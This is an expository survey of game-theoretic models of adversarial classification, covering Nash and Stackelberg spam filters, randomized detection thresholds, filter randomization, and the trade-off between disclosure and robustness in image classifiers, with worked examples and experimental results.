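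The 2009 version claimed that the equilibrium was unique with no bound on the penalties, provided that one side's loss rose and the other's fell as the score increased. Kanzow found a flaw in the proof in 2010, according to the preprint of the later paper, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011). The proof split the matrix into two parts, showed that the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, and concluded that the same was true of their sum, which does not follow. For example, the matrices with rows (1, 10), (0, 1) and (1, 0), (10, 1) each have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has an eigenvalue of −8.

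### Why a second equilibrium is dangerous

If a game is not zero-sum and has several equilibria, both sides can lose when each plays its part of a different one. In a zero-sum game such a mismatch is harmless, because every combination of equilibrium strategies gives the same result. Suppose honest newsletters could identify themselves by a line at the top or the bottom, and the filter could check only one place. Both sides using the top would be an equilibrium, and so would both using the bottom. But if the newsletters put the line at the top and the provider checks the bottom, the filter blocks mail that both sides wanted delivered. Brückner and colleagues warn that in a prediction game, a mismatch can cause arbitrarily large losses for either side.

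To test how much the bound on the penalties matters in practice, the researchers computed the equilibrium repeatedly on samples of 400 emails, starting each time from a different random point. With equal multipliers, the bound is ρ_P × ρ_S = 1. Every run reached the same equilibrium when the product was at or above the bound, and even when it was as low as a quarter of it. With smaller products, some runs did not settle and others moved towards different equilibria. The bound was therefore stricter than necessary in these tests, but a provider that penalises its weights too lightly can still fail to reach a single, stable equilibrium.

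### Two filters and four collections of mail

Brückner and colleagues built two filters on this theory. Nash logistic regression uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yz)), for a message with score z and label y. The sender's loss is log(1 + e^z) whatever the label, because every sender wants a low score. The two losses are therefore identical on honest mail and differ only in the sign of z on spam.

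The Nash support vector machine adapts the support vector machine, a standard method that looks for a wide gap between the two classes. The standard machine's usual loss, max(0, 1 − yz), has a corner, so it fails the first condition for an equilibrium to exist. Brückner and colleagues replaced it with a "trigonometric loss", which is −yz for messages well on the wrong side of the boundary, 0 for those well on the right side, and a piece of a cosine curve in between. A high score on any message again increases the sender's loss. ρ_P × ρ_S must be greater than 1 for this filter, but only at least 1 for Nash logistic regression.

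The researchers tested both on four collections of email sorted by date. The first had 169,612 messages that an email provider collected between 2007 and 2010. The second had 128,117 messages from public mailing lists and a spam trap, dated 1999 to 2006. The third had 108,178 messages from the researchers' own mail, and the fourth was a public research set of 75,496 messages from 2007. Each filter trained on only 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of a collection.

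In the first comparison, a simulated sender either left its mail unchanged or disguised it according to the equilibrium strategy. The score is the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked mail that is spam with the share of spam that is blocked. A perfect filter scores 1.

| Collection | Undisguised: ordinary | Undisguised: Nash | Disguised: ordinary | Disguised: Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
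| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| Public research set | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The table compares ordinary and Nash logistic regression. The Nash filter, which is trained to expect a disguise, does better on disguised mail and worse on undisguised mail. On the provider's mail, it gained 0.013 with the disguise and lost 0.033 without it, so it would be the better choice only if the sender used the disguise more than about 70% of the time. On the mailing lists, 15% would be enough. The Nash support vector machine lost less on undisguised mail, and on the research set it beat the ordinary version even without the disguise.

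At equilibrium against Nash logistic regression, the sender added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message in the provider's mail and removed 31.2. Honest messages gained an average of only 0.7 words and lost 1.0, although the model allowed honest senders to change their mail too. This fits practice, since few people except perhaps newsletter senders write with the spam filter in mind.

The second comparison used real mail from after the training period, which Brückner and colleagues divided into 20 periods for each collection. They counted the periods in which one filter did significantly better than another. Across the 80 periods, Nash logistic regression beat ordinary logistic regression 59 times and lost 5, and the Nash support vector machine beat the ordinary one 65 times and lost 2. The two Nash filters also beat a worst-case filter, trained to withstand the removal of up to 25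 words from each spam message, by 57 to 5 and 57 to 3 respectively. The gains were smallest on the research set, which covered only a few months, so the spam had little time to change.

The Nash filters aged better, but these results don't show that spammers were playing the equilibrium. The test mail had been written to get past whatever filters were in service at the time, not these ones. The researchers also could not estimate ρ_S, the sender's penalty for disguising mail, from recent mail, because changing it made almost no difference there. They fixed it at 8 for one filter and 2 for the other, values that generally worked well. A provider would therefore have to guess the penalty, even though the equilibrium depends on it.

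Training to an equilibrium took up to 150 times as long as training an ordinary filter. Its advantage also shrank as the number of training messages grew, so a large provider with plenty of recent, labelled mail would gain the least.

The later tests also left one strength of the model unused, because they gave every message the same multiplier for lack of information about what individual messages were worth. The 2009 experiments had given the two sides different costs. The provider could delete the spam it caught but had to store all other mail, at a cost proportional to its size, while the spammer cared equally about every spam message. On collections of 65,000 public and 40,000 private emails, the Nash filter needed less storage than its rivals for almost any share of legitimate mail delivered. When Brückner and Scheffer left storage out, a filter that treated the two sides' losses as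 exact opposites did just as well on the private mail and slightly better on the public mail. Modelling the spammer's own interests therefore seems worthwhile mainly when they differ from the provider's in a way the provider can measure.

### When the sender can probe the filter

A static game has the sender choosing without any knowledge of the filter, but spammers can send test messages. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, give three conditions under which playing the Nash equilibrium is the provider's best course:

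- the sender is rational and plays its own part of the equilibrium
- there is only one equilibrium
- the sender knows nothing about the filter before it acts.

If any of these conditions fails, they write, the theory no longer guarantees that the Nash filter is optimal, and the provider may be "ill-advised" to use it. Probing breaks the third, so they switch to a Stackelberg game with the provider as leader.

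If only the third condition fails and the sender discovers the filter's weights, it has no reason to change its disguise. The equilibrium disguise is already its only best response to the Nash filter, because its cost function is strongly convex. In the one-word game, the sender thins the word to 0.5 whether it guesses that w = 0.5 or is told. Publishing a Nash filter therefore does not hurt the provider if the model describes the sender correctly, and it removes the risk that the two sides aim at different equilibria.

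If the sender will see the filter, the provider can do better with a filter other than the equilibrium one. In the one-word game, the provider knows that the sender will answer any weight w with z = 1 − w, so the provider's loss is 1 − w(1 − w) + ½w², which is lowest at w = 1/3.

| Filter | Weight w | Amount of the word left, z | Provider's cost | Sender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on undisguised spam | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
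| Nash | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| Stackelberg | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.278 |

If the provider commits to a lower weight, disguise becomes less worthwhile and both sides are better off. The commitment has to be public, as in the mail provider's game with two checks, because a provider choosing in secret would be tempted to raise the weight.

For a full-sized filter, the provider has to solve

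- minimise over w the largest θ_P(w, x′) among all the x′ that minimise θ_S(w, x′).

This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another. The word "largest" makes it pessimistic, because when several disguises are equally good for the sender, the provider prepares for the one that hurts it most. Bilevel problems are very hard to solve in general, even when every formula is linear.

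Brückner and Scheffer simplified the problem by working out what the best disguise looks like. When the sender pays for the squared size of each change, it does best to move every message in a direction given by the filter's own weights, so that x′ᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw. The only unknown for each message is then a single number, τᵢ, instead of a change to each of thousands of words. The problem becomes

- minimise over w and all τᵢ: Σ aᵢ ℓ_P(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + ½ρ_P‖w‖²
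- subject to τᵢ = −(n/ρ_S) bᵢ ℓ′_S(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) for every i,

where ℓ′_S is the slope of the sender's loss. The simplification requires that the sender can move a message anywhere in the feature space, and that its loss is convex with a slope that changes without jumps. Standard software can then find a solution that no small adjustment improves, but a better one may exist elsewhere.

If the sender's loss is the score itself and all messages count equally, every τᵢ equals −1/ρ_S, so the disguise lowers each message's score by ‖w‖²/ρ_S. Suppose this comes to 0.5. A support vector machine is normally trained to score spam at 1 or more and honest mail at −1 or less. The Stackelberg version is trained to score spam at 1.5 or more and honest mail at −0.5 or less before the disguise, so the usual margins remain afterward. In this case, preparing for a sender who knows the rule amounts to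 adding a safety margin on the spam side.

Brückner and Scheffer compared three Stackelberg filters with Nash logistic regression and the ordinary methods on the same four collections. One filter assumed that the sender had a logistic loss, one a linear loss, and one a worst-case loss, which is the exact opposite of the provider's loss. The table gives the number of periods in which the filter on the left did significantly better, then the number in which it did significantly worse.

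| | Ordinary logistic regression | Ordinary support vector machine | Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | 72:0 | 72:0 | – |
| Stackelberg, logistic loss | 57:5 | 69:6 | 16:14 |
| Stackelberg, linear loss | 48:6 | 54:6 | 17:33 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case loss | 29:0 | 50:8 | 2:57 |

The best Stackelberg filter and the Nash filter performed about equally well, with no significant difference in 50 of the 80 periods, but the Nash filter did better when each was compared with the ordinary methods. The worst-case version performed poorly, which is further evidence that spammers are better modelled as pursuing their own interests than as trying to harm the provider.

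The near-tie provides little evidence about disclosure, because the test mail was written before anyone had seen either filter. The Stackelberg filter should have the advantage when spammers have seen it. A fair test would publish each filter and collect the spam that followed. Until someone runs such a test, the case for the Stackelberg filter is mainly theoretical. The filter doesn't require a unique equilibrium or a sender who is unaware of how it works, though it still relies on the provider's estimate of the sender's costs.

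Later work has mostly tried to make the Stackelberg game easier to solve. According to *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021), the difficulty of bilevel problems severely limits the model's practical use. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) uses a change of variables that, if both sides use squared losses, turns the problem into minimising a sum of squares over the surface of a sphere. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) extends the 2011 model and highlights one of its key steps, Brückner and Scheffer's argument that if several disguises are equally good for the sender, they all look the same to the filter, so the provider need not worry about which one the sender picks.

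### Judging a detector by where it ends up

An equilibrium can also help a defender decide whether a detector is worth building. *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) proposes judging a classifier, and each attribute it uses, by its performance at equilibrium instead of at launch. In its example, a detector raises an alarm when a computer sends more than a certain number of emails a day, a sign that malware is using it for spam. The spammer can avoid the alarm by sending fewer emails, but then earns less. The defender can lower the threshold, but eventually the detector flags too many uninfected computers. At some point neither side can gain by changing its strategy, and the detector's error rate there is the one the defender will face in the long run. If that rate is too high, the defender needs different attributes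 or a way to make evasion more expensive.

Adaptation by adversaries can reverse the ranking of attributes. Suppose one attribute catches 90% of fraudulent loan applications today but applicants can fake it for free, while another catches 60% and costs more to fake than the loan is worth. The first is better at launch, but at equilibrium it catches almost nobody, while the second still catches 60%. In simulations, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues found attributes that worked well at first and poorly in the long run. They also applied the method to online lending, where an applicant might falsely claim to own a home. Checking such claims raises the cost of lying, and a lender can rerun the model with that higher cost to predict whether the checks would be worth it.

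Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also use a Stackelberg game, but in theirs the adversary moves first and the defender then adjusts the classifier. Brückner and Scheffer object that this order is wrong for adversarial learning, because the adversary reveals its disguise before the defender commits to a filter. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues reply in effect that the defender has already made the more important choice, which attributes to monitor, and that adjusting the threshold afterwards is routine. The defender-first model therefore suits cases where the defender publishes exact weights and has to keep them, while the adversary-first model suits cases where adversaries know only which attributes the defender monitors and it can retune the classifier whenever the data change.

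## Detectors with a random threshold

Brückner and Scheffer could find an equilibrium with fixed weights because both sides' cost functions changed smoothly. Most detectors in use instead decide abruptly, flagging cases at or above a threshold and passing the rest. An adversary who knows the threshold can stop just short of it, and lowering it flags more honest users, as with Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues' email alarm. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017) work out what happens when the defender may choose its classifier at random. Their model follows the game to equilibrium, whereas Dalvi and colleagues let each side adapt only once.

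### Payoffs for an attacker among honest users

The detector watches a user who is an attacker with probability p and honest otherwise. It sees the user's behaviour v, such as how many times the user accesses a server. Honest users behave at random, with known probabilities P(v), and ignore the detector. An attacker chooses v to get the highest payoff. The two sides' payoffs are

- attacker: U_A = R(v) − c_d if the detector flags v, and R(v) if it doesn't
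- defender: U_D = −U_A − ((1 − p)/p) × c_fa × (probability of flagging an honest user)

where R(v) is the attacker's reward, c_d is what detection costs it, and c_fa is the cost of a false alarm. There are (1 − p)/p honest users for every attacker, so the defender's payoff counts everything per attacker.

The model assumes that the attacker keeps its reward even if the detector flags it. As Dritsoula and colleagues point out, this does not fit spam, because a blocked message earns nothing. It fits a malicious app, which has already made money by the time the app store removes it. Removal ends the app's future earnings, and c_d stands for that loss. The model also assumes that c_d is the same for every attack, which would be wrong for tax audits, where the fine usually depends on the amount of the fraud.

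### From every classifier to a list of thresholds

With n possible behaviours there are 2ⁿ classifiers, since each behaviour can be flagged or not. Dritsoula and colleagues show that the defender needs to consider at most n + 1 of them. Each of these flags every behaviour whose reward to the attacker reaches some threshold, and one has a threshold so high that it flags nothing.

The defender draws a classifier from a lottery, and the detection probability π(v) is the chance that this classifier flags v. Both sides' average payoffs depend on the lottery only through π, so two lotteries with the same π are interchangeable.

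In equilibrium, the detection probability π never falls as the reward from a behaviour rises. If honest users sometimes do behaviour v but attackers never do, flagging v produces only false alarms, so the defender doesn't flag it. All the behaviours that attackers use must give them the same average payoff, or they would stop using the worse ones. A behaviour with a higher reward must therefore carry a higher risk of detection.

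A random threshold can reproduce any π that rises with the reward. Suppose the defender wants to flag rewards of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. It can set the threshold at 1 with probability 10%, at 2 with probability 20% and at 3 with probability 30%, and flag nobody the rest of the time. A reward of 2 then meets or exceeds the threshold 30% of the time, as required.

A detector that reads several features should combine them according to what the attacker gains from them. A standard method such as logistic regression draws a straight boundary, and Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that training cannot make it optimal unless the attacker's reward is also linear in the features.

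### The equilibrium and how to compute it

Put the possible rewards in increasing order, r₁ to rₙ, and assume that honest users produce each of them at least occasionally. In equilibrium there is a cut-off r_k. Above it,

- the defender sets the threshold at rᵢ with probability (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/c_d
- the attacker chooses rᵢ with probability ((1 − p)/p) × (c_fa/c_d) × P(rᵢ), except possibly at the very top.

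The first formula keeps the attacker indifferent. By moving up one level, the attacker gains rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ but raises its chance of losing c_d, and the two effects cancel. The second formula keeps the defender indifferent, because by flagging rᵢ the defender gains as much from catching attackers as it loses in false alarms. Attackers therefore imitate only the honest users whose behaviour would be most rewarding for an attacker.

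These probabilities usually sum to less than one. The defender puts the remaining probability either on the threshold r_k or on flagging nobody. In the first case, the attacker puts its own remaining probability on the highest reward, and in the second, on r_k. In borderline cases, several equilibria exist.

The algorithm tries each possible cut-off with both places for the defender's remainder, which gives at most 2n candidates. It calculates the defender's payoff for each candidate against the attacker's best response and keeps the one with the highest payoff. If two candidates tie, any mixture of them is also an equilibrium strategy. The second formula then gives the attacker's probabilities.

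This shortcut works because the attacker cannot affect the defender's losses from false alarms. Subtracting those losses from the attacker's own leaves the attacker's choices unchanged and makes the game zero-sum. The defender's equilibrium lottery therefore also maximizes its worst-case payoff, so the defender gets at least the equilibrium payoff even if the attacker is irrational or runs a script that never adapts.

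### One hundred chances to access a server

In the paper's main numerical example, a user has 100 opportunities to access a server. Honest users take each one with probability 0.2, so they average 20 accesses. One user in five is an attacker, who gains 1 per access and loses 120 if flagged. The defender loses 140 for each false alarm.

The cut-off is 23 accesses. The defender sets the threshold at each whole number from 24 to 100 with probability 1/120. With the remaining probability of 43/120, or about 36%, the defender flags nobody. The formulas give these values for selected numbers of accesses.

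| Accesses | Share of honest users | Share of attackers | Chance of a flag | Attacker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 20 |
| 23 | 7.2% | 11.8% | 0% | 23 |
| 24 | 5.8% | 26.9% | 0.8% | 23 |
| 27 | 2.2% | 10.1% | 3.3% | 23 |
| 30 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 5.8% | 23 |
| 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 64.2% | 23 |

Now suppose the defender has to use one fixed threshold and the attacker knows it. The defender's best choice is 32. The attacker makes 31 accesses and never gets caught, and with false alarms included the defender loses 32.8 per attacker. Lowering the threshold by one would increase the loss from false alarms by more than it reduced the loss from the attacker.

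With the lottery, the defender loses only 25.5. The 31st and 32nd accesses each earn the attacker 1, but each also adds a 1/120 chance of losing 120, so the expected gain is zero. The lottery lowers the number of accesses the attacker can make without risk from 31 to 23 and removes any profit from going further.

Dritsoula and colleagues also use the model to study the effect of adding a second feature. In their example, the defender counts accesses to a valuable server and can also measure how many of a user's connections to other machines fail, since malicious scanners tend to have many failures. The defender gains most while the attacker doesn't know about the second feature. Once the attacker finds out and both sides adapt, the defender loses most of that gain but still does better than with one feature. A defender deciding whether to pay for a new sensor should therefore count on the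 smaller gain unless it can keep the sensor secret.

### Choosing between two filters

A provider rarely has a whole range of thresholds ranked by the attacker's reward, and may have only two trained filters, one more accurate than the other. Vorobeychik and Li study how often it should use each filter when adversaries learn from its past decisions. They find that the provider should nearly always either choose between the two with equal probability or use the more accurate one every time.

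Their first model balances the filters' errors against the errors in an adversary's copy. Suppose the filters have error rates ε₁ and ε₂, with ε₂ the lower, and disagree on a share Δ of inputs. If the defender gives weight β to confusing the adversary and 1 − β to accuracy, it should toss a fair coin when

βΔ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂)

and use the better filter when the inequality is reversed. For example, if the error rates are 6% and 4% and the filters disagree on 10% of mail, a weight of 0.1 favours the better filter and a weight of 0.2 favours the coin. The best odds jump from one policy to the other instead of shifting gradually.

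The second model describes a targeted attack, such as an email written to deceive a particular person. The attacker finds a message that gets past one of the two filters. The attack succeeds if the defender draws that filter, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ if the defender draws the other. When the defender uses the first filter with probability p, an attack on the first succeeds with probability 1 − Δ + pΔ and an attack on the second with probability 1 − pΔ. The attacker chooses the attack more likely to succeed, so the defender's best choice is p = 1/2, which makes the two probabilities equal. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, whereas it would always succeed against a fixed filter.

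Choosing between two filters at random helps only a little if the filters are good. Two filters with error rates of 2% can disagree on at most 4% of inputs, so the attack still succeeds at least 98% of the time. Less accurate filters can disagree more, and Vorobeychik and Li reach the odd conclusion that better filters do worse after a targeted attack. They don't recommend bad filters, and they note that many real attacks are less precisely targeted. They also note that random choice doesn't help against an attacker who knows enough to find a message that passes both filters.

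In an indiscriminate attack, the adversary tampers with a broad range of inputs without choosing them individually. In the simplest version, attacking a given filter spoils a fixed share of inputs, however the filter classifies them, and the attacker targets the filter where that share is largest. How often the defender uses each filter does not affect this choice, so the defender should always use the more accurate one. Choosing between the filters at random can help if the attacker targets whichever filter its copy of the detector most resembles and the less accurate filter is much harder to tamper with, because the defender can then draw the attack towards that filter.

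These results differ from the server example mainly because the server attacker tailors its behaviour to the threshold, and so loses a great deal when the threshold is hidden. An indiscriminate attacker loses almost nothing when it cannot predict the filter. Vorobeychik and Li did not test these attack models on real mail, and they considered only a choice between two filters.

### A dispute about image classifiers

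Researchers disagreed about whether randomising was necessary against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proved that their version of the game had no equilibrium in pure strategies, and that under mild conditions a randomised classifier could beat any fixed one. In 2021, Pydi and Jog proved that a differently specified game did have a pure equilibrium.

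Gnecco Heredia and colleagues reconciled much of this in 2023. They showed that randomising over a limited set of classifiers can beat every member of the set. But for any randomised classifier that chooses between two labels, some fixed classifier, possibly outside the set, does at least as well.

The reason lies in the adversary's incentives. In the standard image game, the adversary loses nothing by making a permitted change and cares only about getting a wrong label. Suppose one permitted change gives a randomised classifier its highest chance of error. If the defender applied a threshold to that chance to produce a fixed verdict, the same change would work at every threshold where any permitted change worked, so the adversary doesn't need to know the threshold. The server attacker, by contrast, gains more the higher it goes, so its best move depends on where the threshold is.

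### Publishing the odds but hiding the draw

If randomising helps, the defender has to decide whether to announce the odds. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, give the general theorem that explains the mail provider's gain from commitment. In a two-player game with finitely many pure strategies, if the leader commits to a mixed strategy and the follower plays a best reply to it, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous version of the game.

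The comparison also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a pair of strategies and tells each player only its own, and neither player gains by disobeying. If the follower has more than one best reply, the leader's possible payoffs can form an interval instead of a single number. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) treats these cases in full and compares the whole set of payoffs with the equilibrium payoffs.

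In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that a leader who announces its odds gets at least its Nash equilibrium payoff, if the follower settles ties in the leader's favour. The leader can always announce its equilibrium odds, and every reply that the follower used in equilibrium is still a best reply to those odds. The leader may also find better odds to announce.

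*Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, by Conitzer and Korzhyk, gives an easier proof of the result for correlated equilibria than the original. The usual way to find the leader's best mixed strategy is to solve a separate linear program for each of the follower's pure strategies. Conitzer and Korzhyk merge these into one program and show that its solution is the best correlated strategy the leader could commit to.

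Lin and colleagues show that if the follower settles ties against the leader, there may be no best odds, only odds that come ever closer to a limit. In practice the leader can avoid this problem by moving slightly away from the tie, as the mail provider did by checking spelling with probability 0.44 when 0.4375 would have left the spammer indifferent. The assumption about ties therefore matters less than two others, that the leader knows the follower's payoffs well enough to predict its reply and that the follower believes the announced odds.

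The theorem compares committing to a strategy with simultaneous play, so it does not show that moving first is always better than moving second. Leshem and Tabbach make that second comparison in a model of law enforcement, where the enforcer either commits to a strategy or lets the offender act and then adjusts. They find that committing is sometimes worse, depending on how strongly each side responds to the other.

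In the server example, announcing the odds neither helps nor hurts the defender. The defender's loss equals the attacker's payoff plus the loss from false alarms, and the equilibrium lottery already minimises this total against an attacker who knows the odds. If some attacks harmed the defender more than they benefited the attacker, the defender might gain by announcing different odds that steered attackers towards less harmful behaviour.

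Randomizing cannot beat the best fixed choice if the attacker sees the result of the draw before moving. Lin and colleagues model a defender who chooses where to place sensors in a network and an attacker who chooses routes through it. If the attacker sees the sensors first, each draw is worth only what that arrangement would be worth if it were fixed and public. The value of randomizing is the average of these values, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

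Their smallest example has two routes to different targets and one perfect sensor. The defender gains 1 for each attack it detects and loses 1 for each it misses. An attacker who sees the sensor takes the other route, and the defender loses 1. If the defender tosses a coin to choose the sensor's route and hides the result, the attacker's best response is to try both routes. The sensor then catches one of the two attacks, and the defender breaks even.

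Like the mail provider, the defender can publish well-chosen odds but should use its best fixed rule if it expects the draws to leak. If the server attacker could see every draw, it would always stop one access short of the threshold, or make all 100 accesses when the defender was flagging nobody. The defender's loss would rise from 25.5 to 77.5 per attacker, more than double the 32.8 from a public threshold of 32.

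A hidden draw can also make the attacker's planning harder. In the network model, an attacker that sees the sensors can quickly find its best route with a standard shortest-path algorithm, but finding the best route from the odds alone is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Finding the defender's best odds is also NP-hard. On networks small enough to solve exactly, an approximate method from Lin and colleagues gave the defender payoffs that differed from those of the selected exact solutions by an average of 0.43% on a normalised scale.

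### Retries, fairness and false alarms

In these games the adversary attacks once, but in practice an adversary can often try again. In the server example, an attacker who makes all 100 accesses escapes detection 36% of the time. With five accounts and a fresh draw for each, the chance that at least one escapes is 89%. Retrying does not benefit the attacker in the example because each detection carries a penalty of 120, but an adversary who can open new accounts for almost nothing loses much less when caught. Dritsoula and colleagues find that when the reward is very large compared with the penalty for detection, the attacker always attacks at full strength and accepts being caught.

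Keeping the same threshold for longer prevents an adversary from retrying until a lucky draw lets its attack through, but gives it time to find the threshold. If the defender drew one threshold a day, an adversary with disposable accounts could find it in seven test attacks by halving the range each time. How often the defender should redraw depends on whether retrying or probing is easier for the adversary. The defender can limit both by making accounts harder to obtain.

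A random threshold also treats identical cases differently. If the detector drew a separate threshold for each user, it would flag about 58 of 1,000 honest users who each accessed the server 30 times, though nothing in their behaviour would distinguish them from the rest. This may be acceptable if a flag leads only to a closer look, but is much harder to justify if a flag means losing an account or a benefit. A defender could use the random threshold to decide whom to investigate and base the final decision on what the investigation finds.

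Some of the lottery's advantage comes from sometimes drawing a threshold in the twenties, which also flags more honest users. The lottery flags about 45 honest users in 10,000, compared with 31 for the fixed threshold of 32. The defender accepts the extra false alarms because it values the reduction in attackers' gains more. If the defender gives false alarms more weight, the equilibrium thresholds rise, and attackers move up with them and earn more. Their payoff rises in steps, since small changes in that weight often leave the cut-off where it was. An attacker therefore needs only a rough idea of how much weight the defender gives false alarms.

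## Image classifiers that reveal whether they are defended

In the earlier games, a defender who disclosed anything important published a rule or the odds of a lottery. A company might disclose much less, for example only that its image classifier has some protection against tampering. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured how much knowing this helps an adversary.

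In this setting, the defender deploys either an ordinary classifier or one hardened to withstand small malicious changes to an image. The adversary can alter an image only slightly, and succeeds if the classifier gives it any wrong label. Because the adversary cannot query the defender's classifier, it prepares the altered image using its own surrogate classifier, which can also be ordinary or hardened, and hopes that the defender's classifier mislabels the image too.

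### Nine attacks on two sets of images

Fenaux and colleagues collected 181 public models, 92 ordinary and 89 hardened. They used 18 as surrogates and attacked the other 163 with nine published methods. The images came from two standard research sets, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The adversary could change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

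The table gives the percentage of images that the classifiers mislabelled. Fenaux and colleagues averaged the attack results over all nine methods.

| Images and surrogate | Ordinary classifier | Hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 6.0 | 12.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary surrogate | 77.4 | 14.8 |
| CIFAR-10, hardened surrogate | 25.3 | 20.4 |
| ImageNet, no attack | 24.2 | 28.3 |
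| ImageNet, ordinary surrogate | 57.4 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet, hardened surrogate | 31.3 | 32.3 |

On average, the attacks did better when the surrogate matched the defender's choice. Matching raised the error rate of ordinary classifiers by about 52 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 26 on ImageNet, but that of hardened classifiers by only 5.6 and 2.3 points. On ImageNet, two of the weakest methods did better with ordinary surrogates even against hardened classifiers.

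The adversary does not seem to need a surrogate as robust as the defender's classifier. The researchers tested ten hardened CIFAR-10 surrogates of varying robustness. For every method, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its usefulness was between −0.5 and 0.5. They concluded that robustness matters little, though ten models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) had already found the matching effect on ImageNet with the same limit on changes. It reported that ordinary surrogates raised the success rate by an average of 35.19 points against an ordinary classifier, while hardened surrogates raised it by 6.42 points against hardened classifiers.

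The effect may not hold when the adversary can make larger changes. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, allowed changes of 16/255 on ImageNet and found that hardened surrogates worked better against both ordinary and hardened classifiers. Ordinary classifiers labelled 26.6% of images correctly when the surrogate was hardened and 32.9% when it was ordinary. Hardened classifiers labelled 13.2% and 48.1% correctly, respectively. An adversary in this setting should always use a hardened surrogate, so it would gain nothing by learning the defender's choice. However, Awad and colleagues used a single attack method for this comparison and had hardened their classifiers only against changes of 2/255, so the size of the changes may not fully explain the result.

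### One attack as a game

To measure how much knowing the defender's choice helps the adversary, Fenaux and colleagues modeled each pairing of attack method and image set as a zero-sum game. The adversary's payoff is the percentage of images that the classifier mislabels. These are the payoffs on ImageNet for VNI-FGSM, one of the more effective methods.

| | Defender uses ordinary classifier | Defender uses hardened classifier |
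|---|---|---|
| Adversary uses ordinary surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Adversary uses hardened surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If both sides choose hardened models, the defender can reduce its errors slightly by switching to an ordinary classifier, but the adversary would then switch to an ordinary surrogate.

Suppose the defender uses the ordinary classifier with probability p. An ordinary surrogate then earns the adversary 58.16p + 30.01(1 − p), and a hardened one earns 34.84p + 36.41(1 − p). Both earn 36.07 when p = 0.215. By the same calculation, the adversary uses the ordinary surrogate with probability 0.053. In equilibrium, both sides therefore use hardened models most of the time.

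If the defender has to announce a fixed choice of classifier, the adversary picks the attack that suits it. The adversary then scores 58.16 points against an ordinary classifier and 36.41 against a hardened one. The defender therefore chooses the hardened classifier and loses 0.34 points more than in equilibrium, or 17 extra errors in 5,000 images.

On CIFAR-10, the same attack scores 85.55 against an ordinary classifier when the adversary uses an ordinary surrogate, and 29.82 with a hardened surrogate. Against a hardened classifier, it scores 15.68 with the ordinary surrogate and 29.47 with the hardened one. The defender does better with the hardened classifier whichever surrogate the adversary uses, so the adversary can predict that choice and the defender loses nothing by announcing it.

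### Where the cost of disclosure comes from

Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine methods on both image sets. Disclosure left the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases. The loss ranged from 0.05 to 1.04 percentage points in the five CIFAR-10 cases, with an average of 0.46, and from 0.02 to 0.64 points in the six ImageNet cases, with an average of 0.33.

They used a hardened surrogate of intermediate robustness for these games. Their results for the least and most robust surrogates would instead give 12 and 9 cases in which disclosure causes a loss, none larger than 0.75 points. Disclosure therefore sometimes causes a small loss regardless of the surrogate, but which attacks are affected depends on the surrogate.

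When revealing the classifier's type raises the defender's error rate, the increase equals the probability that the defender would secretly use an ordinary classifier, multiplied by the gap between the hardened and ordinary classifiers' error rates against a hardened surrogate. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, that is 0.215 × (36.41 − 34.84) = 0.34 percentage points. The ordinary classifier does better under this attack only because it is more accurate to begin with. Without an attack, it mislabels 24.22% of images, compared with 28.34% for the hardened one. The attack adds 10.62 points to the ordinary classifier's error rate and 8.07 to the hardened one's.

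If the payoffs counted only the errors that attacks add, hardening would be the better choice against either surrogate in this example, and disclosing it would not hurt the defender. With the same correction applied to all 18 cases, disclosure hurts the defender in only four, by 0.27 points in one and by less than 0.05 points in each of the others. Most of the measured loss therefore comes from the accuracy that a defender gives up by hardening its classifier. A defender should still take that lost accuracy into account, but it would matter less if better training methods closed the gap in accuracy.

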